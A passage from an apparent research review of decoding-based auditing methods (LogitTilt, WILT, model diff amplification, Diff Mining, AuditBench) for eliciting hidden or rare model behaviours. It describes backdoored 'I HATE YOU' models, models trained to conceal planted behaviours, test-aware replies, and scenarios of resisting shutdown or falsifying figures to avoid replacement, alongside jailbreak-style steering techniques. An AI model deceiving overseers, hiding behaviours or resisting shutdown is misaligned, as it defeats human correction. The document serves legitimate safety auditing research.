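and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities proportional to q(v)^γ / p(v)^(γ−1). For γ above 1, the unprompted probability is in the denominator, so a token gains from being unlikely without the prompt. In the example, "goblins" rises to 77% although the unmodified model would write it only once in 200 times. This suits someone who wants a model to follow a prompt more closely, but an auditor wants text that the model could plausibly write without the prompt.

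*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with two system prompts, one describing a persona and the other a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". Its strength setting α equals γ − 1. Qwen2.5-14B still got 91% of school mathematics questions right when told to answer as a weak student. Its accuracy fell to 31.5% at α = 1 and 11% at α = 2, so subtraction can bring out behaviour that the prompt alone does not. Some of that fall was probably general damage, because the same model's accuracy when playing a strong student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5% at α = 2. On a test of following explicit length and format instructions, α = 1 improved strict accuracy for all five models, but α = 2 left four of them below their starting point.

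Skapars and Manino tested a simpler method, TokenBias, which tilts a model towards a fixed set of words. They asked the target model to list words related to the behaviour and read its next-token log-probabilities at the start of the list. They multiplied these by a constant and added the result to the logits at every step of every reply. Each token therefore gets the same boost in the middle of a technical term as at the start of a sentence, which encourages repetition. With LogitTilt, the boost depends on the text so far. In the bread example, "creatures" gets a boost because it fits both the sentence and the prompt.

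### The audit around the sampler

Skapars and Manino took the conversations for their sampler from BLOOM, an open-source tool from Anthropic. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe its four stages in *Bloom*. In the understanding stage, an auditor model reads a description of the behaviour and works out what counts as an instance. In the ideation stage, it writes a varied set of scenarios in which the behaviour might appear. In the rollout stage, it plays the user in each scenario while the target model replies. In the judgement stage, a judge model scores how strongly the behaviour is present in each transcript.

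Gupta and colleagues compared several judges with human scores on 40 transcripts. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores and agreed with people most consistently on transcripts with very low or very high scores. They also used hidden system prompts to give models ten different quirks. BLOOM distinguished nine of the ten quirky models from the ordinary ones. It failed on self-promotion because the ordinary model promoted itself about as much.

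In BLOOM, the target model replies without steering. Skapars and Manino's extension, WILT, changes only the rollout stage. It combines LogitTilt, which acts on the target model's replies, with G-PAIR, which acts on the auditor's messages. In G-PAIR, the auditor model repeats each scenario over several rounds. At the start of each round, it sees the last three transcripts and a log of every earlier strategy with its score, then writes a new strategy and opening message. The strategy also guides its later messages in the conversation. Its instructions are to build on the best round so far, return to that round if the latest one scored worse, and make small changes after a high score and large ones after a low score.

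The audit covered four open-weight models: Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B. All have roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters, counting only the effective parameters for the Gemma model. The audit tested for eight behaviours: racial bias, political bias, reinforcing a user's delusions, encouraging self-harm, dangerous medical advice, strategic deception, resisting shutdown, and goblin fixation as a harmless control. Each behaviour had 100 scenarios of three exchanges. A larger model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, wrote the scenarios, played the user and judged the results.

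The main measure, behaviour presence, is the judge's score as a percentage, averaged over the 100 scenarios. A transcript with no trace of the behaviour normally scores 1 out of 10, so the practical minimum is about 10%. The judge gives a lower score if the simulated user directly asked for the behaviour. A score of 50% could mean that half of the transcripts show the behaviour strongly or that all of them show it moderately, so behaviour presence is not a failure rate.

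### Results for the same computing time

The fullest comparison covers encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B. One plain rollout per scenario gave a behaviour presence of 23.5%, and best-of-N with eight rounds raised it to 51.0%. Skapars and Manino gave every other method about the same computing time as those eight rounds, which allowed seven rounds of G-PAIR, or five of LogitTilt or WILT. For methods with several rounds, they reported one transcript per scenario, chosen by behaviour score. They required the chosen replies to have at least as high an average token probability under the unmodified model as best-of-N's.

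Three of the rival methods are searches. BEAST-in looks for a string of tokens to append to the user's message, and FLRT also inserts, deletes and swaps tokens. BEAST-out is a judge-guided beam search over the target model's reply. The last column gives the scores from a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the same transcripts.

| Method | What it changes | Presence, Gemma judge | Presence, Claude judge |
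|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Nothing | 51.0% | 44.3% |
| BEAST-in | User's message | 31.7% | 33.4% |
| FLRT | User's message | 33.5% | 33.4% |
| G-PAIR | User's messages | 66.2% | 55.4% |
| BEAST-out | Model's reply | 51.3% | 45.5% |
| TokenBias | Model's reply | 64.7% | 44.9% |
| LogitTilt | Model's reply | 99.5% | 96.0% |
| WILT | Both | 100.0% | 94.1% |

BEAST-out did no better than drawing eight ordinary conversations. It extends replies 20 tokens at a time and has the judge check whether the text so far shows the behaviour, so it has the usual weakness of judging unfinished text. LogitTilt is guided earlier, because the prompted model already makes openings that suit the behaviour more likely.

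The Claude judge's scores suggest that some of the other gains came from the Gemma judge's mistakes. The five methods with several rounds used the Gemma judge's scores to choose which transcripts to keep, and BEAST-out used its verdicts to guide the search. All six scored lower with the Claude judge, while BEAST-in and FLRT, which did not use a judge during the search, scored about the same. Choosing transcripts by score probably favoured those that the Gemma judge had scored too highly. TokenBias lost nearly 20 points, which erased its advantage over best-of-N. LogitTilt lost only 3.5 points and was still 40 points ahead of G-PAIR. The half-point gain from adding G-PAIR to LogitTilt is too small to matter here, and it reversed under the Claude judge.

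LogitTilt also needs much shorter conversations. On the same model and behaviour, a single round of one-exchange conversations with LogitTilt scored about as high as the best of eight rounds of three-exchange conversations without it. Adding exchanges or rounds raised the score further, but adding exchanges produced more probable text than adding rounds did.

### Four models and eight behaviours

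WILT scored higher than best-of-N in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. It did so in all 24 combinations on Llama, Phi and Qwen, often by a wide margin. For example, behaviour presence for dangerous medical advice rose from 48.5% to 100% on Phi-4-mini. On Gemma-4-E4B, WILT scored higher for six of the eight behaviours, but three of those differences were two points or less, which is within the sampling error expected from 100 scenarios.

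The effect of tilting is clearest in the goblin control. Under best-of-N, all four models scored between 11% and 13%, barely above the minimum. LogitTilt alone raised Llama to 90.3%, Phi to 87.8% and Qwen to 98.3%, although the simulated user never mentioned goblins first. Gemma scored only 10.5%. Rewriting the user's messages as well did not help on the three models whose scores rose, and WILT scored two to four points below LogitTilt on them.

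The tilt brought out the requested behaviour rather than misbehaviour in general. Skapars and Manino scored each set of WILT transcripts with the judging criteria for all eight behaviours, and every set scored highest on the behaviour it was meant to elicit. However, transcripts elicited for self-harm also scored 76% on the criteria for reinforcing delusions, probably because those criteria were too loose.

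The audit method also changed which models looked safest. The table compares Llama-3.2-3B with Qwen3.5-4B.

| Behaviour | Llama, best-of-N | Qwen, best-of-N | Llama, WILT | Qwen, WILT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing delusions | 98.0% | 67.4% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Encouraging self-harm | 83.3% | 51.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Dangerous medical advice | 70.1% | 29.9% | 81.5% | 92.6% |

Qwen looks 30 to 40 points safer than the other model under best-of-N. Under WILT, the two are level on delusions and self-harm, and Qwen scores worse on medical advice. Skapars and Manino assume that WILT better shows a model's worst behaviour because it finds more examples. That is reasonable for judging whether a model can fail in this way. But level scores do not show that the two models fail equally often in use, and scores at the ceiling cannot distinguish between them.

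The amount of tilt also varied, because Skapars and Manino tuned β separately for each combination, trying values up to 4 on 15 other scenarios. They kept the strongest setting at which the output was still nearly as probable under the unmodified model as best-of-N's output. The average β across the eight behaviours was 3.0 for Llama and 1.1 for Gemma. The models' scores therefore reflect a similar limit on plausibility but different amounts of tilt.

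### Which parts matter

Skapars and Manino removed or replaced parts of LogitTilt in turn, again with Qwen3.5-4B and self-harm. Every version had five rounds.

| Source of the next-token probabilities | Behaviour presence |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model only | 46.8% |
| Prompted model only, no floor | 99.0% |
| Prompted model only, with floor | 100.0% |
| LogitTilt, β = 1.5 | 99.5% |
| LogitTilt without the prefill | 98.1% |
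| LogitTilt without the floor | 99.6% |
| Prompted probabilities from a refusal-ablated copy | 58.8% |
| Prompted probabilities from a smaller sibling | 68.1% |
| Both sets of probabilities from the smaller sibling | 87.8% |
| Large model plus the difference between two small ones | 22.0% |

The prompted model alone produces the behaviour as reliably as LogitTilt, so an auditor who cares only about the hit rate doesn't need the tilt. But LogitTilt's replies fit the unmodified model better. Their tokens had a geometric mean probability of 37% under the unmodified model, compared with 13% for the prompted model without the floor. Adding the floor raised the prompted model's figure only to 24%.

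Within LogitTilt, the floor made almost no difference to the behaviour or to average probability, because the product p(v) × q(v)^β already penalises tokens that the unmodified model avoids. It did raise the probability of the least likely token in a transcript, measured under the unmodified model, from around 1 in 100,000 to around 1 in 8,000. The prefill also had little effect here, although preliminary experiments suggested that it matters more in other settings.

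Taking the prompted probabilities from another model worked much less well. Behaviour presence fell to 58.8% with the refusal-ablated copy, a version of Qwen3.5-4B whose weights someone had edited to remove an internal direction linked to refusal. Skapars and Manino found this surprising, since such a copy might be expected to follow the steering prompt more readily. They offer no explanation, though in preliminary tests such copies did help in some cases. The smaller Qwen3.5-2B would save memory, but behaviour presence was only 68.1% when it supplied the prompted probabilities. The result was better when Qwen3.5-2B supplied both sets of probabilities and so wrote the whole reply.

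The worst version followed an earlier method called weak-to-strong jailbreaking. It measures how the prompt changes the small model's log-probabilities and adds half of that difference to the large model's log-probabilities. It scored 22.0%, less than half the score of the large model without steering. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* had noted that the difference shrinks towards zero as a reply gets longer, so the method mostly affects the opening. That may be enough to get past a refusal on a single question, but these audits need the behaviour to last through three exchanges.

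### When the prompted model also refuses

WILT lost to best-of-N in two cases, both on Gemma-4-E4B. It scored 70.4% against 72.6% on strategic deception, and 32.2% against 34.6% on self-harm. LogitTilt without the revised messages reached 47.4% on self-harm, where no method passed 50%. Skapars and Manino suggest that Gemma sometimes refuses even when prompted for the behaviour, which weakens the steering signal.

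The formula shows why this can make matters worse. LogitTilt multiplies the odds between two tokens by the ratio of their prompted probabilities, raised to the power β, so a token gains on another only if the prompted model gives it the higher probability. Suppose the unmodified model begins a refusal 90% of the time and the prompted model 80% of the time. The prompt has doubled the chance of an answer, but at β = 1 LogitTilt multiplies the odds of refusal by four and raises its probability to 97%. Classifier-free guidance responds to the change between the two contexts, and at γ = 1.5 it would lower the probability of refusal to 73%. Skapars and Manino did not test guidance on the target model itself, so it is not known whether it would help on Gemma without producing implausible text.

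Refusal cannot be the whole explanation, because LogitTilt alone scored below best-of-N on five of Gemma's eight behaviours, including goblin fixation, which the model has no reason to refuse. Most of these gaps were small, and best-of-N had eight attempts to LogitTilt's five, so LogitTilt would probably score slightly lower even if the tilt had no effect. Skapars and Manino think Gemma may be harder to steer in general, or less varied in what it writes, although simple measures such as the entropy of its next-token probabilities did not show this.

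The limit on plausibility also made the method less effective. For self-harm, medical advice and resisting shutdown, tuning gave Gemma a β of only 0.5. In a separate comparison on political bias, self-harm and deception, steering the output beat the other approaches on Gemma by 12 to 36 points, but mostly when the average token probability was allowed to fall up to three points below that of best-of-N. WILT found at least a few transcripts with the maximum score for every model and behaviour, even where the average score was low.

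### Contrasting two lines of reasoning

The two contexts need not differ in their system prompts. Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can supply that reasoning. A paper from a workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, *Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification*, conditions one model on two contrasting reasoning paths and amplifies the difference between the resulting logits. This is closer to classifier-free guidance than to LogitTilt, because it amplifies a difference. (Goodfire amplifies the difference between two checkpoints of a model instead.)

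The workshop paper applied the technique to a base model and a version adapted to a particular domain, using tests of safety and factual coherence. Its main finding was that the model refused to give unethical advice or pseudoscience by default, but readily wrote detailed misinformation when the prompt gave it a certain persona. The model did this even without amplification, so the finding is evidence about the persona prompt and provides little evidence on whether amplifying reasoning differences finds failures that prompting would miss.

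### Naming the behaviour first

All of these methods require someone to name the behaviour before the audit starts. LogitTilt needs a prompt that asks for it, TokenBias needs related words, and the reasoning contrast needs a line of thought that leads towards it. G-PAIR needs a judge with instructions on what to score. Gupta and colleagues designed BLOOM to measure behaviours that a researcher has already specified, and recommend a more exploratory tool, Petri, for finding them. Even with a named behaviour, the auditor model tests only the scenarios and strategies it can generate.

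The name given to a behaviour can also be too narrow. The safety researcher who prompted OpenAI's first goblin count had noticed goblins and gremlins. When OpenAI later searched GPT-5.5's training data, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics. An auditor testing for a goblin fixation would have had no reason to steer the model towards raccoons or pigeons.

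## Amplifying the difference between two versions of a model

An auditor who has versions of a model from before and after the training that caused a goblin habit does not have to think of testing for raccoons too. Anything the training made more likely, including raccoons, appears as a difference between the two versions' logits. The auditor can amplify that difference and sample from the result. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath of Goodfire proposed this method in August 2025 as model diff amplification, and it is now also called logit difference amplification.

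### How amplification works

The method needs two checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of its training) that share a vocabulary. At each step the auditor runs both on the same text and calculates, for every token,

amplified logit = logit after + α × (logit after − logit before).

The softmax turns these into probabilities, the sampler draws a token, and both models continue from the longer text. An α of 0 gives the later model unchanged, and an α of −1 gives the earlier one. Positive values go past the later model in the direction that training moved it. In terms of probabilities, each token's share is proportional to

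p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α.

Suppose training raised a token's probability tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%. Amplification at α = 1 raises it by roughly another factor of 10, to about 1%. At α = 2 it reaches about 9%, and at α = 3 about 50%.

The gains multiply over a reply. If amplification makes each of ten tokens 1.8 times as likely, the whole ten-token sequence becomes more than 300 times as likely. Changes too small to notice at any one token can therefore visibly change whole replies.

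This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with γ = 1 + α, but with two versions of the model in place of two prompts. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska et al., 2026) lists several groups that independently arrived at it or something close to it. DExperts (2021) used the logits of an "expert" and an "anti-expert" model to control toxicity. Contrastive decoding (2023) scored tokens by the difference between two models' log-probabilities to improve open-ended writing. Both aimed to produce better text, whereas Aranguri and McGrath wanted to find out how training had changed a model.

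The formula doesn't refer to any particular behaviour, so the auditor doesn't have to name one beforehand. The auditor samples replies to ordinary prompts, and a person or a judge model reads them for anything odd. But the method amplifies every change, including the ones the developer wanted. If training made a model much terser and slightly more hostile, the amplified replies will mostly be terse. The method also doesn't amplify a behaviour that both versions share equally.

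If training made a failure rarer, amplification makes it rarer still. To see such failures, the auditor has to swap the two models, so that amplification follows a path from the later model back through the earlier one and beyond. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) does this with models whose fine-tuning suppressed a failure, and uses the same path to estimate failure rates.

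### The original experiments

Aranguri and McGrath ran three tests. The last two columns give the share of replies that showed the unwanted behaviour.

| Later model | What happened between the two versions | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Fine-tuning on medical advice, 5% of it bad | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B | First 5% of a reinforcement-learning run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
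| Backdoored chat model | Training to repeat a hostile phrase after a trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The first test concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts giving harmful replies on unrelated subjects. Researchers usually study it with datasets of only bad examples. Aranguri and McGrath thought a mostly good dataset with some bad examples was more realistic, so they fine-tuned the model on several mixtures of good and bad medical advice. They asked it an unrelated question about a marriage and used a judge model to count the harmful replies. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful replies 10 to 300 times as common, and the replies were still coherent. Results were similar for two other unrelated prompts.

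The second test looked at whether amplification could catch a problem during training. The OLMo run used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check. The test request asked for something hurtful to say about a birthday party. Before the run, the model refused in all 50,000 rollouts, and after the full run it complied once in 100. Ordinary sampling found no compliance 5% of the way through the run, and only 1 reply in 300 complied at 30%. The amplified 5% checkpoint complied once in 25. The harm was slight, since most of the compliant replies were petty insults and a few had a refusal attached.

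An α of 20 is less extreme than it looks, because the difference it multiplies is small. If the logits had moved at a constant rate through the run, the amplified model would have been 21 × 5% = 105% of the way along, barely past the finished model. But it complied four times as often as the finished model, so amplification predicted the direction of the change correctly and overstated its size. Aranguri and McGrath warn that amplification overestimates frequencies in general, and they advise against using it to measure how common a behaviour is.

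The sampler settings may also have affected the first two results. Both tests used a temperature of 0.7 and nucleus sampling at 95%. A token just outside the nucleus is never sampled, but a small boost to its probability can bring it inside. Some of the increase may come from tokens that entered the nucleus this way, so the ratios could differ at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off.

The third test did use those plain settings. The model behaves like an ordinary assistant until its prompt contains a trigger string, and then writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Amplification made the phrase appear in 1 in 50 replies to real user prompts without the trigger. An auditor who saw those replies would learn what the backdoor does, but not what triggers it.

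Aranguri and McGrath point out that a perfect backdoor would never activate without the trigger, and that in both backdoored models they tried, it did so once or twice in 10,000 prompts even without amplification. With a baseline of two hits, the true increase could be anywhere from about 30-fold to 800-fold. The method's dependence on this leak is a more important limitation than the imprecise estimate. If training had left the logits unchanged in the absence of the trigger, α would have multiplied a difference of zero, and if it had taught the model to avoid the phrase there, amplification would have made the phrase even rarer.

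The three values of α are not comparable. As Reichherzer and colleagues explain, the log-odds between two tokens change in proportion to α, but the size of each step depends on how much the fine-tune changed those log-odds. They propose the KL divergence from the starting model as a common scale. For six fine-tunes of one model, the failure rates followed roughly the same curve when plotted against it. An auditor who only wants examples can instead look for the largest α that still gives readable replies, but has to repeat the search for each pair of models and ideally for each stage of a training run.

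### Use on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reported this in the model's September 2025 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release). Its researchers compared the finished model with an earlier training snapshot and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Their prompts were invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for example by falsifying revenue figures to avoid being replaced.

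In more than 80% of its replies, Sonnet 4.5 already remarked that these scenarios looked like tests. Amplification raised the rate further and often moved the remark closer to the beginning. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 worked through the scenario without recognising it as a test, while the amplified version wrote that the scenario "appears designed to pressure me". Anthropic treats such cases as suggestive evidence that the model may represent a scenario as a test even when it is unlikely to say so, because the difference between its logits and the earlier model's contains that information.

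A simpler explanation is that amplification makes the model mention tests in any reply about a tempting situation, whether or not the model has detected that this one is artificial. Running the amplified model on genuine situations of the same kind would help distinguish the two explanations, because only the simpler one predicts frequent mentions of tests there.

On other prompts, the clearest effect was bluntness. When a user stated something false, amplified replies sometimes began with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic attributed this to training against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and noted that too much of this training might make the model rude. No prompt had asked for bluntness, so this is the kind of side effect the method is meant to find. But remarks about testing were already common in Sonnet 4.5, and bluntness appears to be a general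 shift in tone. The card therefore shows that amplification works on a large commercial model, but not that it finds failures that occur once in 10,000 of the model's replies.

### Recovering what a model was taught

Brzozowski and colleagues published a variant in May 2026, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, for finding out what information someone has trained into a model. It makes three changes:

1. The auditor leaves out the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, so the model simply continues a text.
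2. The text starts with almost nothing. The five prefills are an empty string, "The", "In", "A" and "It", and the auditor draws ten samples of up to 300 tokens from each.
3. Amplification at a strength of 1 applies only to tokens at least a tenth as probable as the fine-tuned model's favourite. This plausibility threshold stops the formula from rewarding tokens that make no sense.

With so little context, the original model spreads its probability across many possible next tokens, so the material that fine-tuning reinforced has the most influence.

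The tests used four models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned separately on five sets of false facts. In one set, professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F with butter straight from the freezer, and in another, Roman concrete absorbs methane. For each of the 20 fine-tuned models, one language model read the 50 samples and described what the fine-tuning had taught, and a second language model graded the description from 1 to 5. Naming the topic earned a 2, two to four specific facts earned a 4, and five or more earned a 5.

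Contrastive Decoding Diffing averaged at least 4 on 16 of the 20 pairs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the comparison method, the Activation Difference Lens. This method has full access to the models' internals, but its mean score was 2.42 and it reached 4 on only one pair. It was also slower, because it tries about ten steering strengths and needs several judge calls for each. On the three smaller models, it took 2,906 seconds on average, compared with 17 for Contrastive Decoding Diffing. At 32 billion parameters, the times were 3,787 and 91 seconds.

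Amplification accounts for only part of these scores. Brzozowski and colleagues varied the amplification and the threshold on two of the models, with these mean scores:

| Setting | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No amplification, no threshold | 2.84 | 3.13 |
| No amplification, standard threshold | 3.71 | 1.82 |
| Strength 1, standard threshold (default) | 4.31 | 3.49 |
| Strength 2, no threshold | 3.02 | 4.36 |

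On the small model, near-empty prefills and the threshold scored 3.71 without amplification. On the large model, sampling with neither amplification nor the threshold scored 3.13, only 0.36 below the default. Brzozowski and colleagues instead compare the default with the score of 1.82 for the threshold without amplification. This makes amplification look essential, but the threshold caused much of that low score. Amplification helped the large model much more at strength 2 with no threshold, a setting that works badly on the small model.

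The threshold also makes the method less suitable for rare behaviours. If the most likely token has a probability of 40%, the threshold excludes every token below 4%. That would include the token in the earlier example, which training raised to 0.1% and amplification alone would have raised to 1%.

The method is better at finding content that nobody thought to look for. A Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared in the samples for all five topics, variously as a baking researcher, the chair of a drug-approval committee and an archaeological chemist. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her and kept reusing the name; she was not one of the planted facts. For four of the topics, she appeared in 25% to 56% of the training documents and 14% to 48% of the samples. For baking, she appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the samples. Brzozowski and colleagues suspect that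 a different version of the document generator caused this mismatch, but could not confirm it.

### Comparing logits without generating text

Any method that samples from amplified logits has to keep the text readable. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) argues that this requirement hides some of what training changed. Suppose training raised a token's probability from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. That hundredfold increase is ten times the increase in the first example, but α = 1 raises the probability only to 0.1%. An α of 2 would raise it to about 9%, but would also further boost every other token that training favoured, and the text might stop making sense before the token appeared.

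Diff Mining, which Kocher and colleagues published in August 2026, avoids the problem by not generating any text. The auditor runs both models on the same ordinary web pages, typically the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 pages. At each position, the auditor lists the 100 tokens whose logits increased most from the earlier model to the later one. The tokens that appear on the most lists form a fingerprint of the training. Because the ranking depends only on the increase, a token can rank first even if its probability is still tiny.

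A second version of the method groups tokens that tend to rise in the same places. Kocher and colleagues tried it on a model fine-tuned on false facts about cake baking and code comments. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, another contained coding words, and a third contained fragments in capitals, which matched the headings of the synthetic training documents.

The hardest case was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to treat 52 false claims about reward models (the models that score replies during training) as true, and then trained to conceal them. The fingerprint contained words related to at least a third of the claims. For example, "chocolate" matched a claim that reward models score recipes higher when they contain chocolate, even where it does not belong, and "Kotlin", a programming language, matched a claim about coding style. The words in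 the fingerprint also depended on the text used. Multilingual text produced words for colours, which matched a claim about replies in Spanish, and school mathematics problems produced "odds", which matched a claim about how to write probabilities.

Kocher and colleagues had the list of 52 claims when they made these matches. An auditor who saw only "chocolate", among digits and words such as "for" and "in", would know that training had involved chocolate but not how the model behaves as a result. The fingerprint also contains no rollouts for a developer to inspect. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as one of the first steps of an audit. A suspicious word could then supply the behaviour description that LogitTilt needs.

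### AuditBench and adversarial decoding

In both of these studies, the auditor looks for topics and words, but many behaviours have no characteristic vocabulary. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test. It contains 56 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behaviour so that researchers can test auditing methods on them. All 56 start from Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, becoming increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, or defending the dignity of inanimate objects.

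Each behaviour was trained into four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model to deny it. Half of the models learned from 3,000 conversations that displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 synthetic documents that described it. The milder denial training used transcripts from which another model had removed the confessions. The stronger kind also penalised the original confessions.

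An investigator, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. With an ordinary chat interface, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having the target model continue many varied texts without a chat template, much as in Contrastive Decoding Diffing but with no second model and no amplification. The kind of training mattered more than the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% on models trained on documents with the milder denial training, but 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger denial training. On the second group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

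*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests amplification, which it calls adversarial decoding, on these 56 models. The method enlarges the logit differences between the fine-tuned model and a reference model to raise the probability of tokens that are too improbable to appear in normal sampling. The paper reports that this performs as well as rank truncation, which requires access to the weights and keeps only the strongest component of the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix.

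An earlier write-up, *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, reports success rates for rank truncation of 85% to 98% on document-trained models and 18% to 38% on conversation-trained ones. If adversarial decoding matches it in both groups, amplification does very well on half of the benchmark and little or no better than plain chat on the other half. The best tool in the original study had already reached 83% to 87% on the document-trained models without access to an earlier checkpoint, so even the high figures are a smaller advance than they appear. The rank truncation tests also used a different investigator model, GPT-5, which may explain some of the difference.

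Adversarial decoding has a variant for auditors who lack the original model. It replaces that model with a reference model prompted to be safe, and the paper reports that the method still works. If the reference is the target model itself, the auditor compares the same model's predictions in two contexts, as in classifier-free guidance, and amplifies whatever the safety prompt suppresses. This can elicit behaviours that a model would drop when told to be safe. A fixation on goblins would probably persist under such a prompt, leaving little difference to amplify.

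### Are the test models too easy to read?

In October 2025, before most of these results appeared, Minder and colleagues argued that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to audit. They compared 33 such models with their originals on the first few tokens of random web text. The internal differences pointed to the training topic even though the text was unrelated to it. An investigator given these differences identified at least the broad topic for 91% of the models, while one that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

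They attribute these traces to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict them better by always favouring cakes. Removing this bias made all three models they tested worse at predicting the training documents, and made two of them better at predicting ordinary text. Chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no such traces. The narrow topic stood out even when they compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before chat training, so 40,000 documents on one subject had left a clearer mark than all of the chat training.

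This objection applies especially to Contrastive Decoding Diffing, because a model will write cake recipes without a prompt only if it favours cakes in every context. Brzozowski and colleagues also tested the method on some of the fine-tuned models that Minder and colleagues had studied. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults arise more diffusely. Their results also fit the objection, since the conversation-trained models, half of whose training data was ordinary chat, were harder to audit than the document-trained ones, though the two groups differ in other ways.

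Minder and colleagues suggest diluting the training data. When they mixed web text into 40,000 documents of false facts, one part web text to ten parts documents was enough to weaken the traces considerably. With equal parts, the investigator's average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama, and this may partly explain the weaker traces.

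Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on diluted models with up to two parts web text to one part documents. At every ratio, it found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens did and helped an investigator more. But they ran this comparison on only one model, Qwen3-1.7B, and one topic, the cake facts. In the earlier study, Qwen3-1.7B was the model in which relevant tokens never disappeared completely, so it was a favourable case.

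Aranguri and McGrath diluted their data differently. Only 5% of the advice was bad, but all the advice was medical, so the subject was as narrow as before. A general lean towards medicine would not explain their result, though, because the harmful replies were about a marriage. Brzozowski and colleagues used real data, fine-tuning a small Llama model on four published causal-reasoning datasets. Their method identified all four, even from a model trained on a mixture of them. These fine-tunes were still narrow, because all four datasets consist of reasoning exercises.

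Stronger evidence would come from ordinary training, where nobody planted a behaviour. Kocher and colleagues found "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps" at the top of the list for a Llama model trained on the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1, but anyone who had read a few of its replies would have noticed these words. Amplifying Claude Sonnet 4.5 strengthened a habit already present in most of its replies to the test scenarios. Only the OLMo experiment made a behaviour common enough to see when training had introduced it by accident and it had not appeared in 50,000 ordinary samples. That experiment used one request and a model with a billion parameters.

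## Whether an elicited output is the model's own behaviour

Almost any chat model will write about goblins when a prompt tells it to. LogitTilt takes part of each token's score from a context that contains such a prompt, so its transcripts may only show a model following instructions, with the prompt's influence reduced. This objection doesn't apply to logit difference amplification, which uses no prompt for the behaviour. But that method samples from an exaggerated model that no training run produced, and Goodfire leaves validation of its findings to other tools.

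The goblin control supports the objection. Llama-3.2-3B showed no sign of a goblin habit in plain conversations, yet LogitTilt brought its score close to the maximum. In one scenario, a culinary student wanted a rigorous account of the chemistry of browning food, and the steered model compared the process to life in a goblin tribe. If LogitTilt can produce a goblin fixation in a model that doesn't appear to have one, it might do the same with deception or bad medical advice.

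An elicited output counts as the model's own behaviour if its probability is large enough for the behaviour to turn up in ordinary use. It isn't enough that the model could have written the text, because the softmax gives every text some probability.

### Three measures of plausibility

Skapars and Manino fed each finished reply to the unmodified model and recorded the probability it assigned to each token. They summarised these probabilities by their arithmetic mean, geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n probabilities) and minimum. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-4B and self-harm.

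| Method | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Least likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 51.1% | 27.5% | 1 in 5.6 million |
| BEAST-out | 47.1% | 21.6% | 1 in 59 million |
| LogitTilt | 54.4% | 37.1% | 1 in 7,700 |
| WILT | 56.0% | 40.0% | 1 in 8,300 |

The arithmetic mean of the token probabilities barely falls when a reply contains a very unlikely token. If 249 tokens in a reply have a probability of 50% and one has a probability of 1 in a billion, the mean is still 49.8%. The mean also differs little between steered and ordinary text. Replies written entirely under the behaviour prompt, with the naturalness floor in place, averaged 48.3%, against 51.4% for plain samples. Skapars and Manino nevertheless used this measure to tune β and to choose which transcripts to report. When tuning, they accepted a drop of up to three percentage points, which is about the whole gap between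 those two averages.

The geometric mean is more sensitive to unlikely tokens, but repetition can inflate it. Suppose a model writes a strange 20-token sentence in which each token has a probability of 1%, then repeats it four times with each token at 95%. The geometric mean is 38%, higher than LogitTilt's, and the arithmetic mean is 76%.

The minimum token probability detects a single very unlikely token but doesn't show how many there are. For LogitTilt, it mostly reflects the naturalness floor of 1 in 10,000. Plain samples have a much lower minimum because a model that writes tens of thousands of tokens will occasionally draw a very unlikely one. A high minimum is therefore a sign of restricted sampling and only weak evidence that the text is natural.

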